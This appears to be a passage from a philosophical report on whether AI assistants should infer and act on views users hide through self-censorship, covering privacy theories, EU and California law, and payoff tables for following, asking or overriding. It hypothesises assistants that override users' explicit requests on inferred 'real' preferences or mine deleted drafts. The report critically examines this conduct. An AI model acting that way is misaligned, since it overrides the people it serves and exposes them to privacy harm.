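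Ruth has less of an excuse than the company, which can argue that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on. She could close the page tonight whatever anyone else does. Professing the standard restrains her by letting other people hold her to it. Suppose she values reading a hostile article at 3 in the moment, and would lose 8 from embarrassment if friends who knew her standard found out. She will resist as long as she thinks the chance of discovery is above three in eight. If she had never professed the standard, she would have much less to be embarrassed about. But if she becomes so good at hiding her lapses that she thinks the chance is below three in eight, the profession stops restraining her.

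So professing a standard binds people only if they let others hold them to it. Ruth doesn't have to announce every hostile thought, but she might tell one friend about the website and ask him to bring it up, or accept it when a colleague says she was short with someone. She would be a plain hypocrite if she denied ever having such feelings so that people would think well of her, or if she condemned her brother for reading the same articles and excused herself.

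### Three questions about a silence

These arguments suggest a test for whether a silence expresses a commitment:

- Would the person still withhold this if disclosure carried no penalty?
- Do they approve of the inclination?
- Do they approve of its being kept out of account?

Elford similarly holds that self-censorship is pernicious to the extent that people give in to others' judgments about what to say or believe without sharing them. The philosopher J. P. Messina, whom Elford discusses, distinguishes fear of bad personal consequences from an authentic judgment that something isn't fit to say. Elford thinks this is roughly right, but points out that the feared consequences needn't be personal.

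A penalty here therefore means something others would do in response, whether to the speaker or to someone close to him. If Daniel lied only to protect a partner at the same firm, he would still be lying because of a penalty. The penalty doesn't have to be real. Elford imagines a student, Nathan, who hides his politics because he reasonably but wrongly believes that professors will mark him down. The hurt feelings of Omar's friend don't count as a penalty, because Omar has his own reason to spare them and would have it even if his friend could do nothing to him.

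Disregarding an inclination means giving it no weight when deciding what to do for the person who has it. That is different from keeping it secret, which is all Daniel wants.

| | Daniel's private opinion | Ruth's hostility | Omar's envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would he or she still withhold it without a penalty? | No | Yes, except perhaps from a close friend | Yes |
| Does he or she approve of it? | Yes | No | Undecided |
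| Does he or she approve of its being kept out of account? | No, provided that it stays secret | Yes | Yes |
| What the answers suggest | The opinion is his value, and the silence is protection | The restraint is her value | The silence is his value, whatever he decides about the envy |

Daniel would be glad if his news and his private letters reflected what he really thinks, as long as nobody at work could find out. Ruth might want an assistant to know about her hostility so that it could help her avoid the website, but she wouldn't want it to treat the hostility as a reason to show her more. Asking whether people approve of an inclination doesn't give Omar an answer unless we also ask about the silence. Bratman's account of policies gave him an answer too.

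### Where the test fails

People may censor these answers too, just as they can censor answers about second-order desires. On his work account, Daniel's safest reply is that he isn't hiding anything. Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* reports research by the economist Luca Braghieri, who found that concern about image can make people's public statements up to 50 per cent less informative. There is no reason to expect what people say about their own silence to be exempt. Omar, by contrast, could answer truthfully at little risk, but asking him whether he approves of his envy brings up what he wanted to leave unmentioned.

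Silence with mixed reasons is hard to classify, even if everyone is honest. Elford quotes the philosopher John Horton's view that self-censorship inextricably combines a person's own decision with outside pressure. Suppose Omar stays silent whenever his reasons for silence add up to more than 5, and we test for a commitment by asking whether he would stay silent without the penalty. If kindness and fear of his friend's contempt each count for 6, he would stay silent without the fear, so his silence counts as a commitment. If each counts for 3, he is silent now but would speak without the fear, so his silence counts as a result of fear. Yet kindness makes up half of his reasons in both cases. The test usefully shows whether his own reasons would be enough to keep him silent, but not how much they contribute.

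The test is least reliable when the penalty has shaped the person's approval. Samuel would give the same answers as Ruth, so his restraint also counts as a value under the test, however much his congregation shaped his judgment. Elford contrasts two people whose community calls atheism an evil heresy. Deborah remains an atheist but keeps quiet because she fears her peers' disapproval. Hercule has been told this so often that he believes it. The test identifies Deborah's silence as fear, but it detects nothing in Hercule's case because he no longer has anything to withhold.

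Elford's example of Harriet shows that pressure can also distort what people think of their own silence. People have called her ignorant and stupid so often that she sincerely believes she has nothing worth saying. She would stay quiet even if speaking carried no penalty, and she approves of disregarding her opinions, so she answers those two questions as Omar does. If a few months among people who listened to her would change her mind, that would be some evidence that her silence was never a commitment. Samuel already lives among people who wouldn't punish him, and his answers haven't changed.

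## Whether inferring what a person withheld wrongs them

Suppose Daniel's assistant correctly infers from a deleted sentence and a few late-night searches that he is gay and sees nothing wrong with being gay. It tells nobody, and it stops choosing articles that match the disapproval he professes at work. Daniel's private opinion counts as his value under Frankfurt's, Watson's and Arpaly's theories, but he might still object that none of this was the assistant's business.

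Knowing what a person values doesn't give anyone permission to act on it. Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, imagines Yella, who is gay and has two long-standing desires. She wants to fight discrimination against gay people, which gives her a reason to be open about herself, but she also wants to avoid suffering it, which gives her a reason to keep quiet. If a friend outed her to help her cause, the friend would be acting on something Yella values. According to Menges, the friend would still infringe her right to privacy, because outing her conflicts with her other desire and she hasn't waived the right. An assistant that knew all of Yella's values would need her permission too.

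### What privacy protects

Andrei Marmor grounds the right to privacy in people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, adopt his account and explain that the control need only be reasonable because nobody can, or should, fully control how other people see them. On Marmor's account, someone violates the right by manipulating a person's surroundings in a way that reduces this control without justification, so how they found something out matters more than what they know. A manager who opened Daniel's letters would take away his choice about which side of himself to show her. If she passed him and his partner in the street by chance, she would learn the same fact without violating his right.

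James Rachels connected privacy with relationships, arguing that people can behave differently with a spouse, a student and an employer only if they have some control over what each of them knows. In a passage quoted in *Don't Look* (Munch 2021), he says that a fact about someone is another person's business if a specific relationship between the two entitles the other person to know it. A doctor may ask about a patient's health and a bank about a borrower's debts, but a stranger who asked either question would be prying.

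Munch thinks Rachels never quite explained why relationships create duties to leave people's secrets alone, and offers a new argument. People who enter a friendship or a professional relationship commit themselves to its norms, including norms about who should know what. Someone who ignores those norms fails to respect a commitment that the people in the relationship have chosen to make. The argument is harder to apply to an assistant because its role is unclear. Daniel's assistant drafts his letters as a secretary would, and he tells it things he might tell a friend, but it runs on his employer's account.

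Véliz (2022), in *Self-Presentation and Privacy Online*, agrees that people value privacy partly because it helps them manage how they appear, but argues that privacy is different from control over self-presentation. A man whose wife has seen him at his worst has little privacy from her, yet he can still act the polished professional when she is in the audience. If she interrupted his talk to describe how he looks in the morning, she would mainly embarrass herself. Véliz also imagines spies who bug a woman's house because they suspect the cousin who lives with her. They never interfere with how she presents herself and don't plan to pass on anything about her, so she keeps control over her self-presentation even though she has clearly lost privacy.

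Conversely, a person can lose control over self-presentation without losing privacy. An employee who has to wear formal clothes loses some control over how he appears, but nobody learns anything about him. In a similar case from Menges, a housemate secretly encrypts your emails so that your friends can't read the news that you are in love. You can no longer present yourself as you want to, but the news stays more private than you would like. Véliz concludes that control over self-presentation is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy.

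The dress code and the blocked email show that Marmor's account covers too much. The spies are a less decisive example, because a defender of Marmor could say they are an audience too. The person they are watching would have behaved differently had she known they were there, and they have taken away her chance to do so.

### An assistant that infers a secret and tells nobody

Whether a silent assistant violates Marmor's right also depends on who counts as Daniel's audience. If only his colleagues count, he has lost no control, because they still see what he chose to show them. If the assistant or the company that runs it also counts, he has lost some control, because the assistant inferred a side of him that he had not shown.

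For Véliz, privacy depends on what others know or can observe. She discusses a woman who is visibly anxious when she meets her former partner with his new lover. Friends who say nothing are being kind, but her feelings stopped being private when her friends noticed. Similarly, if an assistant noticed Omar's envy and never mentioned it, it would spare him the awkward conversation that Nagel's conventions are meant to prevent, but he would already have lost some privacy.

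This assumes that software can notice things in the relevant sense. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weak access, which is merely acquiring personal information, from strong access, which requires some subject to perceive or understand it. A security camera has only weak access until someone watches the recording. The paper considers two views of what strong access requires. On one, understanding what the information means is enough, so AI systems may have strong access relatively soon. The other requires conscious experience, which is a more demanding condition.

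If assistants have only weak access, a silent one might even protect privacy. Register and colleagues suggest that a person could get "accessless" therapy from a chatbot, with no other mind learning what they said, if the system kept the information secure. But weak access can still do harm, since an algorithm could use what it has inferred to refuse someone a mortgage without any human knowing the reason.

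Rachels's account is the most lenient towards the silent assistant, because Daniel's relationships don't change as long as the other people in them learn nothing. But it would be hard to keep the inference from them. Register and colleagues point out that one person's assistant might disclose something sensitive to another person's assistant while making arrangements. An assistant can also reveal a secret by acting on it. If Daniel's assistant starts recommending gay news, a colleague who glances at his screen will see what it inferred, even though it has told nobody.

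Storing inferences creates a further risk. Marmor argues that the fear of an employer misusing medical information is not directly a matter of privacy. Munch disagrees, arguing that a privacy violation can be wrong partly because it risks uncovering information that someone could abuse, even if nobody does. Suppose better recommendations are worth £50 a year to Daniel, and each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that the record reaches his employer and costs him £40,000. His expected loss is £80 a year, which is more than the recommendations are worth to him. The assistant took this risk on his behalf, so he has a complaint before anything leaks.

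### Whether legitimate information permits any inference

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends what he calls the Inference Principle, under which someone who obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't know that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, and he wouldn't want Tom to know that his are failing. Tom infers this anyway, and it seems odd to say that he has violated Smith's rights by doing so. In another example, Jones keeps telling his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones wanted to keep his politics private, but Mainz thinks Tim hasn't wronged him either.

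Mainz borrows the structure of this argument from Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. If Tim was entitled to each piece of information and reasoned correctly from it, it is hard to identify a step that wronged Jones. Mainz adds that privacy theorists commonly hold that merely knowing something about a person can't violate their rights. He also applies the principle to inferences from other people's data, such as guessing someone's politics from their outspoken friends. An assistant would be making much the same kind of inference if it became more confident about Daniel because a survey showed what his colleagues privately think.

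Rumbold and Wilson start from Radar, an app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline. People who signed up received an alert when tweets by anyone they followed suggested distress or suicidal thoughts. The app monitored the followed accounts without telling their owners or asking for their consent. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. A petition against the app appeared within days, and the charity permanently took Radar offline nine days after the launch.

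Rumbold and Wilson argue that the charity wrongly assumed that people who publish something give up their rights over everything it implies. They hold that a person can waive a right only intentionally. Their example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage medical research, not realising that it reveals a rare genetic disorder. A researcher who spots the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy, because she chose to publish the DNA but not the diagnosis.

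They accept a surprising consequence. If Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party and he set out to deduce her condition from her anecdotes, he would infringe her right even if he kept the answer to himself. Several qualifications make this less extreme:

- People have no duty to avoid inferences they can't help making, such as realising from one mouthful that a friend didn't spend the summer at cookery school.
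- The duty covers only information that one has reason to think the person wanted to keep private. Rumbold and Wilson would allow researchers to look for flu in public tweets, but not for suicidal thoughts.
- Infringing the right can be justified overall, for instance by telling relatives that your sister has lost her job so that they can support her.

Mainz replies that people can sometimes waive rights by accident, because consent may depend on what they communicate rather than what they intend. He also thinks the view is too demanding. Under it, if Tim knew that he couldn't help guessing a person's politics from their truck, he would have a duty to look away when Jones drove home, or to plug his ears when Jones began talking about the engine.

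That objection has less force against an assistant. Tim can't help drawing a conclusion, but a company can decide whether to build a feature that looks for hidden opinions and whether to store what it finds. A language model may pick up clues about Daniel's sexuality simply by processing his messages, much as Tim can't help noticing the truck. But recording those clues in a profile takes a further decision, and the company loses little by not recording them.

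Munch challenges Mainz's side more directly by comparing statistical inference with using an X-ray machine to look inside someone's safe. Munch argues that the interests usually said to make the X-ray wrong, such as control over self-presentation and protection from abuse, can also count against some inferences, even though an inference gives only a probability and the X-ray shows what is there. An employer who was 95 per cent sure that Daniel was gay could dismiss him as easily as one who had seen a photograph. Munch also argues that people may sometimes have a duty to suspend judgment about others' private affairs, though this requires more control over our beliefs than many philosophers think we have.

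Mainz answers that the X-ray is wrong because of how it obtains the information, whereas a statistical inference can start from facts that the person freely shared. The difference is real, but it doesn't remove the harm to Daniel, and Mainz doesn't claim that it does. He allows that using an inference may be wrong even if making it was not. Mainz's principle would therefore permit the assistant to draw its conclusion about Daniel, but it doesn't also permit the assistant to use that conclusion to choose Daniel's news.

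### The two sides applied to Daniel

Mainz's principle protects the assistant only if it obtained its information legitimately. Daniel deleted the sentence so that nobody would read it, and if the software records deleted text without his knowledge, the principle doesn't protect the assistant. Mainz also accepts that gathering harmless facts can be illegitimate if it involves deception. Tom would arguably have deceived Smith if he had asked Smith about his treatment in order to draw a conclusion that he knew Smith couldn't foresee and wouldn't want. The same would be true of an assistant that was designed to find what people hide and asked Daniel about his holidays for that purpose.

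The principle does help with facts that Daniel offers freely. If he asks for a hotel room with one bed for himself and a man called Peter, Mainz would allow the assistant to draw the obvious conclusion, and even Rumbold and Wilson would probably say it couldn't avoid doing so.

Rumbold and Wilson's view counts against the inferences needed to correct for self-censorship. On their view, the better the evidence that Daniel is hiding something, the more reason the assistant has to think he wants it kept private, and so the stronger its duty not to find out what it is. The assistant may not know that a particular fact is secret until it has inferred it, but its designers can know in advance that many people conceal their sexuality at work and that few conceal their taste in music.

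A defender of the correction could appeal to their third qualification and say that the infringement is justified because it serves Daniel better. That would be plausible if he were in danger, but it is much less plausible when the benefit is a better choice of articles and he could lose his job.

Ruth's case exposes a gap in their account. They exempt judgments of character because other people decide whether someone is moral or wise, so it isn't a private fact that the person may choose to disclose. "Ruth is prejudiced" looks like such a judgment, while "Ruth reads hostile articles at midnight" is a fact about what she does. An assistant could hardly judge her prejudiced without first collecting facts like that, so the exemption is of little use to it. Omar's envy seems closer to the suicidal thoughts that Radar looked for than to a judgment about his character, though the stakes are far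 lower.

### The dignity objection

These inferences are troubling partly for reasons unrelated to secrecy. When an assistant corrects for self-censorship, it estimates how much self-censorship has distorted Ruth's account of herself, adjusts for that, and acts on the result. The dignity objection is that doing this without involving her treats her account as a faulty measurement. Other people would normally treat it as testimony, which they might doubt but would let her defend.

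The objection applies when a system acts on its inference instead of what the person says and gives them no chance to respond. It doesn't apply to merely noticing something. It holds even if the inference is correct, because Ruth would still have no say in how the assistant interprets her.

Susser (2016), in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship*, explains why it matters that people take part in how others interpret them. People influence how others see them by choosing what to reveal and by helping others interpret it, which Susser calls social self-authorship. A teacher sees a student fall asleep in every class and concludes that she is irresponsible. If he asks, he learns that she works at night and looks after her young son in the mornings. The teacher's information is accurate, but it gives him the wrong idea of her until she explains it. Ruth could likewise correct what someone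 infers from her late-night reading. She may linger over an article because it attracts her, or because her brother sent it to her and she is working out how to answer him.

According to Susser, information technology makes this kind of authorship both invisible and unnecessary. It is invisible because people often don't know who is forming an impression of them. The travel company Orbitz, for example, showed more expensive hotels to people using Apple computers, who didn't know their computer affected the results. It is unnecessary because monitoring people's behaviour and guessing what they want is much cheaper than asking them. A company can therefore leave people out of shaping how it sees them without having anything against them.

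The objection is strongest in Ruth's case, because she is sincere. If she says she wants to be rid of her hostility and the assistant sets this aside as self-censorship, it dismisses her honest view of her own life. Daniel has little ground to complain that the assistant disbelieves his professed disapproval, because it isn't his real opinion. His main complaints are that the assistant went looking for that opinion and that it put him at risk. He has a claim to decide where his real opinion should have any effect, but a direct question on his work account could expose him, so the assistant has to involve him without asking him to admit what he thinks.

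In some cases, the objection should give way. Someone who shows signs of a stroke needs an ambulance even if he insists he is fine. But this exception depends on the urgency and on how bad it would be to wait, and neither applies to someone's choice of reading.

### Friends and doctors read people too

A natural reply is that people have always inferred what others withhold. A good friend can tell that Omar is envious, and a doctor may suspect that a patient drinks more than he admits. Neither asks permission first, and both may act on what they infer without saying so. Mainz argues that if Facebook violates people's rights by inferring their politics from their friends', then everyone violates everyone else's rights all the time.

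The reply does show that inferring what someone has withheld can't always be wrong, but a company differs from a friend in other respects. Susser points out that only a limited number of people see someone in person, and that they notice only some of what he does and forget much of it. Omar's friend, for example, will probably have forgotten the pang of envy by next year. A company can record nearly everything a user does online, keep it indefinitely and make it available to any number of people. Register and colleagues add that information can be hard to delete from a neural network that has learned it.

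Omar can also see his friend raise an eyebrow, guess what she is thinking and make a joke of it, and he knows enough of her weaknesses to expect some tact. He can't do this with an assistant, even if it seems to confide in him. Register and colleagues review evidence that human-like features encourage people to feel rapport with such systems and tell them more. The user then discloses as people do in a friendship, but learns nothing comparable in return.

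Doctors don't confide in their patients either, so reciprocity can't be essential. Patients accept the imbalance because the doctor has a limited role and a duty of confidentiality, and because, as Rachels would say, their health is the doctor's business. A doctor who used what she noticed in the consulting room to guess how her patients vote would be outside that role.

The differences in power matter most for Daniel. Susser accepts that snap judgments about people are nothing new, but argues that the stakes are higher when governments and companies make them, because their decisions usually affect people's lives more than an individual's do. A friend who guesses that Daniel is gay can't fire him. If the friend were also his manager, she could, even if she had guessed it herself without a computer.

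None of these differences is inevitable. An assistant that ran only on Omar's phone and regularly erased its memory would resemble a discreet friend more than a company database does. Rumbold and Wilson borrow a model of such discretion from Jane Jacobs's book about American cities. Joe Cornacchia, who kept a delicatessen in her neighbourhood, usually held about a dozen of his customers' keys. They trusted him because he was responsible and friendly, and because he thought it was none of his business whom they let into their homes.

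### The law on inferred data

According to Mainz, lawmakers probably shouldn't extend privacy law to inferences from legitimately obtained information. European law takes the opposite approach. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing certain kinds of data, including data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs and data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

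The EU Court of Justice held on 1 August 2022, in case C-184/20, that this protection extends to facts people can deduce from other data. A Lithuanian law required the heads of certain publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could work out the official's sexual orientation from that name, so the Court treated publishing it as processing sensitive data, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself.

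In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. This helps a sincere colleague of Daniel's whom a system wrongly labels as gay. In 2024 the Court held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion didn't entitle Meta to target advertisements at him using other data about his orientation gathered outside its platform. This fits Rumbold and Wilson's account, in which disclosing one thing in public doesn't waive a person's rights over everything related to it.

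These cases concerned publication and advertising, so they don't settle how the law treats a clue that a model picks up in passing and never records. A company that wrote "gay" in Daniel's profile would have a much weaker legal case. Envy isn't on the Article 9 list, but a record of Omar's envy would still be personal data, so a company would need a legal basis for keeping it and Omar could ask to see it. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, so it doesn't stop Omar's friend from guessing.

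In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited the special protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. The published proposal dropped that change but added an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite measures to keep them out. An assistant designed to look for such facts would have difficulty relying on that exception.

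Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned two relevant uses of AI. The first is using biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort individuals by traits including political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. The second is inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Because the Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, the second ban would cover a system that judged Daniel's mood from his face in a video meeting, but not one that judged it from the wording of his emails. The first ban would also not cover an assistant that inferred his sexuality from his drafts, though the GDPR would still apply.

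The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, explicitly counts as personal information any inferences that a business draws from personal data to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes. This would cover inferences about Ruth's hostility and Omar's envy as well as Daniel's opinion. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can generally require a business to disclose the inferences it has made about them, even if it drew them from public sources. People can also limit how a business uses their sensitive information, but only if the business uses it to infer things about them.

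State regulations in force since January 2026 also require businesses such as Daniel's employer to carry out a risk assessment before using automated processing to infer things like an employee's preferences, reliability or behaviour from systematic observation at work.

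## Following, asking or inferring: what a system can do when it suspects concealment

When Daniel asks for a letter backing his employer's policy, an assistant that suspects he disagrees with the policy could write the letter anyway, ask him privately whether he means it, or act on its suspicion and write something milder. The best choice depends on how likely he is to welcome the milder letter and how much asking would harm him.

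Here, a correction counts as welcome if the person would approve of it beforehand, knowing what the assistant was about to do. Approval afterwards isn't enough, because an assistant that fed Ruth hostile articles for a year might make her glad to have read them.

### Payoffs for the three responses

Suppose that following what the person says scores 0 and a welcome correction scores 10. An unwelcome override scores −20, because it changes the words of someone who meant them, or feeds an impulse that someone is trying to overcome. Asking costs 1, for the interruption. If p is the chance that the correction is welcome, the expected scores are:

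| Response | If welcome | If unwelcome | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow what the person says | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on the inference | 10 | −20 | 30p − 20 |
| Ask, and get a truthful answer | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 |

At p = 0.5, acting is worth −5 and asking is worth 4. Asking is the best response when p is between 0.1 and 0.95. Below that range, asking doesn't justify the interruption, and above it, p is high enough for the assistant to act without asking.

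This is the off-switch game with a price on the question. Asking is the best response when its cost, c, is smaller than both the expected benefit of a correction and the expected harm of an override:

c < min{ 10p, 20(1 − p) }

A designer could easily set p too high by using the chance that Daniel is hiding something instead of the chance that he would welcome a correction, which is lower. Suppose the assistant is 80 per cent sure that he privately disagrees with the policy. If he does, there is a 90 per cent chance that he stands by that view, and if he stands by it, a 70 per cent chance that he wants it to affect this letter. Multiplying these gives a p of about 0.5. An assistant that used 0.8 would calculate an expected gain of 4 points from acting, when the correct figure is a loss of about 5.

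### When the question is dangerous

The penalty for asking is only 1 point if nobody else sees the question. On Daniel's work account, "Do you really support this policy?" would appear on his screen and might stay in a log that his manager can read. Suppose this exposure raises the total penalty to 6. Asking is then worth 10p − 6 and is the best response only when p is between 0.6 and 0.7. Even then, it beats the alternatives by less than one point. If the penalty rises above about 6.7, asking is never best.

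With p at 0.5, asking Daniel is now worth −1 and acting is still worth −5, so the assistant should write the letter he asked for, even though it is 80 per cent sure that he disagrees with what the letter says.

Frightened people may also censor their answers. Suppose only one in five of those who would welcome the correction admits it when the assistant asks. The expected benefit of asking falls from 10p to 2p, so even if asking subtracts only 1 from the payoff, it is best only when p is between 0.5 and about 0.68. If it subtracts 6, asking is never worthwhile. A denial is also weak evidence. If the assistant starts with a 50 per cent estimate that Daniel would welcome the correction and he says he means every word, it should lower that estimate only to 44 per cent. It would lower it to zero if it assumed he was telling the truth.

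These scores leave out the harm that acting on an inference can do to a person's privacy and dignity. If that harm takes 3 off the score whenever the assistant acts on an inference, acting scores higher than following only when p is above 0.77.

Including this harm in the calculation doesn't fully deal with it, because the assistant has to go through Daniel's messages, and perhaps his deleted drafts, to estimate p. It has already intruded on his privacy before it can compare the options. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether an assistant should look for concealment at all.

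### Responses that need no diagnosis of the individual

#### Lowering the cost of candour

In Kuran's model, Daniel lies at work because the reward for lying outweighs the loss of self-respect. An assistant can't make his manager more tolerant, but its designers can reduce the reward for lying to it by limiting who reads what he says. They could offer conversations that leave no record, or a settings page where people choose their news topics without explaining why. If the reward then became smaller than the loss of self-respect, he would tell the assistant the truth, and it wouldn't have to guess.

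The protection has to be real, and Daniel has to believe in it. A "private" mode on an account his employer controls would be worse than none, because he might trust it.

Designers can also make a question safer by having the assistant ask it of every user. Before drafting any letter about a workplace policy, the assistant might ask whether to give the writer's own view or only explain the company's. A colleague who saw this question on Daniel's screen would learn nothing about him. His answer would reveal little, since many sincere supporters of the policy would rather keep their opinions out of a business letter.

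#### Keeping options open

The assistant could also write a letter explaining the policy and the company's reasons for it, without saying that Daniel has always thought homosexuality is wrong. Daniel can add that himself if he wants to.

Suppose this neutral draft scores 4 if he would welcome a correction and −1 if he is sincere and wanted something warmer. Its expected score is 5p − 1, which beats following when p is above 0.2 and beats acting when p is below 0.76. It also beats the question with a penalty of 6 at any p below 1. A question with a small penalty that he would answer truthfully is better still, so the neutral draft is most useful where asking is dangerous.

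Because the range is so wide, an assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of p, and a figure for the whole group may be enough. If a list experiment showed that 30 per cent of the firm's staff privately disagreed with the policy, and three-quarters of them would welcome a neutral letter, p for a typical employee would be about 0.22. The neutral draft would then be a reasonable default for the whole firm, and the assistant would never have to examine Daniel. The drawback is that sincere supporters would have to ask for a stronger letter.

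In Ruth's case, keeping options open means the assistant should make changes that are easy to undo. If she reads three hostile articles one night, it shouldn't fill her feed with similar ones the next morning.

#### Offering the same information to everyone

The Samaritans app scanned tweets for signs of distress to find people who needed help. Showing a helpline number to every user would have reached many of the same people without singling anyone out. An assistant could similarly include a line about discrimination law whenever anyone at Daniel's firm asks about staff policy. If Samuel asked what his church teaches about homosexuality, the assistant could give him the same answer it would give anyone else, including that some congregations read the same texts differently.

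This approach has drawbacks too. If one reader in fifty needs the line about discrimination law, the other forty-nine have to skip it. Someone also has to choose what everyone sees, so the approach isn't neutral. Samuel's pastor might object to any mention of other congregations, and offering everyone a link to the hostile website would be bad for Ruth.

### Whether guided reflection reveals values

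Even where asking is safe, people may not have worked out what they want. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a system that tries to help people work this out.

Twenty-one people from the University of Waterloo watched a blue agent pick apples in a small grid of four orchards, one of which belonged to it. They briefly explained whether it was behaving respectfully. A language model then guessed what they were basing their judgments on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other features for them to consider and respond to. The conversation took about 16 minutes on average. Afterwards, each person labelled 50 scenes as respectful or not, and a language model given the whole conversation predicted their labels on 20 scenes it hadn't seen. For comparison, Blair and colleagues had a similar system make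 predictions from people's explanations alone.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on the scenes a person called respectful and its accuracy on the others. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The system with the reflective conversation scored 68 per cent and the one without it scored 59. The 95 per cent interval for the improvement was 5 to 13 points.

In another study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger when it couldn't avoid harming someone. The reflective system predicted 65 per cent of their choices and the other system 53 per cent. With so few people, the interval for the difference was much wider, from 4 to 27 points.

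Conversation wasn't always the best source of evidence. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own choices predicted 79 per cent of the rest. The same method predicted only 59 per cent in the orchard study, and a network trained on everyone's orchard labels did no better than guessing. People apparently meant different things by "respectful", and a short conversation with each of them helped most when meanings differed in this way.

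These results show that the system predicted people's later answers better, but not that it knew more about their values, because people labelled the scenes after the conversation. Blair and colleagues report that the features suggested in it led several participants to revise what they counted as respectful.

A participant might at first care only about whether the agent stays in its orchard. The system suggests also considering whether the agent picks up rubbish, and she agrees and labels the scenes accordingly. A model given the exchange will predict her labels better than one without it. If the system had instead suggested considering how close the agent stood to its neighbours, she might have adopted that standard, and the model might have predicted her labels just as well.

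Blair and colleagues might not see this as a defect. They hold that people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences rather than report existing ones, so there may have been no earlier standard for the system to find. But then it matters who guides the construction, which researchers could test by randomly varying the system's suggestions and asking people a month later whether they still stood by their answers. If people reached similar standards whatever the system suggested, that would be much better evidence that the conversation had brought out something of their own. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier preprint by the same researchers, appears to describe the same two studies, so it isn't a second test.

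Participants also had little reason to hide their opinions about apple-picking. On his work account, Daniel could spend 16 minutes giving a fuller version of the views he professes, and the system would then predict very accurately what he would profess later. Ruth would probably get more out of the conversation, because she could explain that her real view is the 2 she gives the hostile website in company, and that she doesn't want her late-night 7 to count. A system that suggested Omar consider envy would have brought up the subject he wanted to avoid.

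### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should be aligned with norms that fit its social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with preferences. In their view, the people the role affects should negotiate and agree on these norms.

An assistant that suspects concealment can therefore often decide what to do without deciding which side of the person is real. A good human secretary who realises that Daniel is gay would book the hotel room he asks for and not tell his colleagues that he is gay. She wouldn't search his wastepaper basket for more evidence or rewrite his letters to match what she thinks he believes. Her understanding of her job is enough to guide her, even if she has no theory of the self.

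Such norms can permit some uses of an inferred secret. If Daniel asked her to book a holiday for himself and Peter in a country that imprisons gay men, she could mention the local law, much as she might warn any traveller about a risk. The warning would help with the task he gave her, but using her guess to change what he reads would go beyond that task.

The right norm depends on the assistant's role, though, and one assistant may have several. If Ruth asks for a hostile article, a librarian should hand it over, but a coach she hired to help her stop reading such things should ask whether she is sure. Ruth can settle which role applies by telling the assistant what kind of help she wants, without having to disclose anything on the nights when she is tempted.

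Negotiating the norms is harder. Daniel's employer pays for his assistant and may want one that reports suspicious behaviour. If the firm held an open meeting to agree on the rules, Daniel would have good reason not to argue for confidentiality, since his colleagues might wonder what he had to hide. The people who most need confidentiality would be the least likely to speak up for it, falsifying their preferences in the negotiation as they do in everything else at the firm. A secret ballot would help, if the firm allowed one.

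Even unanimous norms can be bad. In Huck's Missouri, most people with a say in the matter would have agreed that a loyal servant should report a runaway slave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want agreement from all the relevant stakeholders, who would include the slaves. But a company that collected only the norms its customers already follow could easily leave such people out.

### The rules that developers have published

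In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. A model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked, or suggest a pause before they send an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. On the payoffs above, an assistant that was 96 per cent sure should act without asking, but under OpenAI's rule it should still leave the decision to the person.

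KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes more detailed rules for what models may do with memories and other context. A model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. Preferences it infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

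These rules work well for Ruth. She asked for balanced news, so the time she spends on hostile articles can't override her request. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that users may ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once described herself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give her the arguments on both sides.

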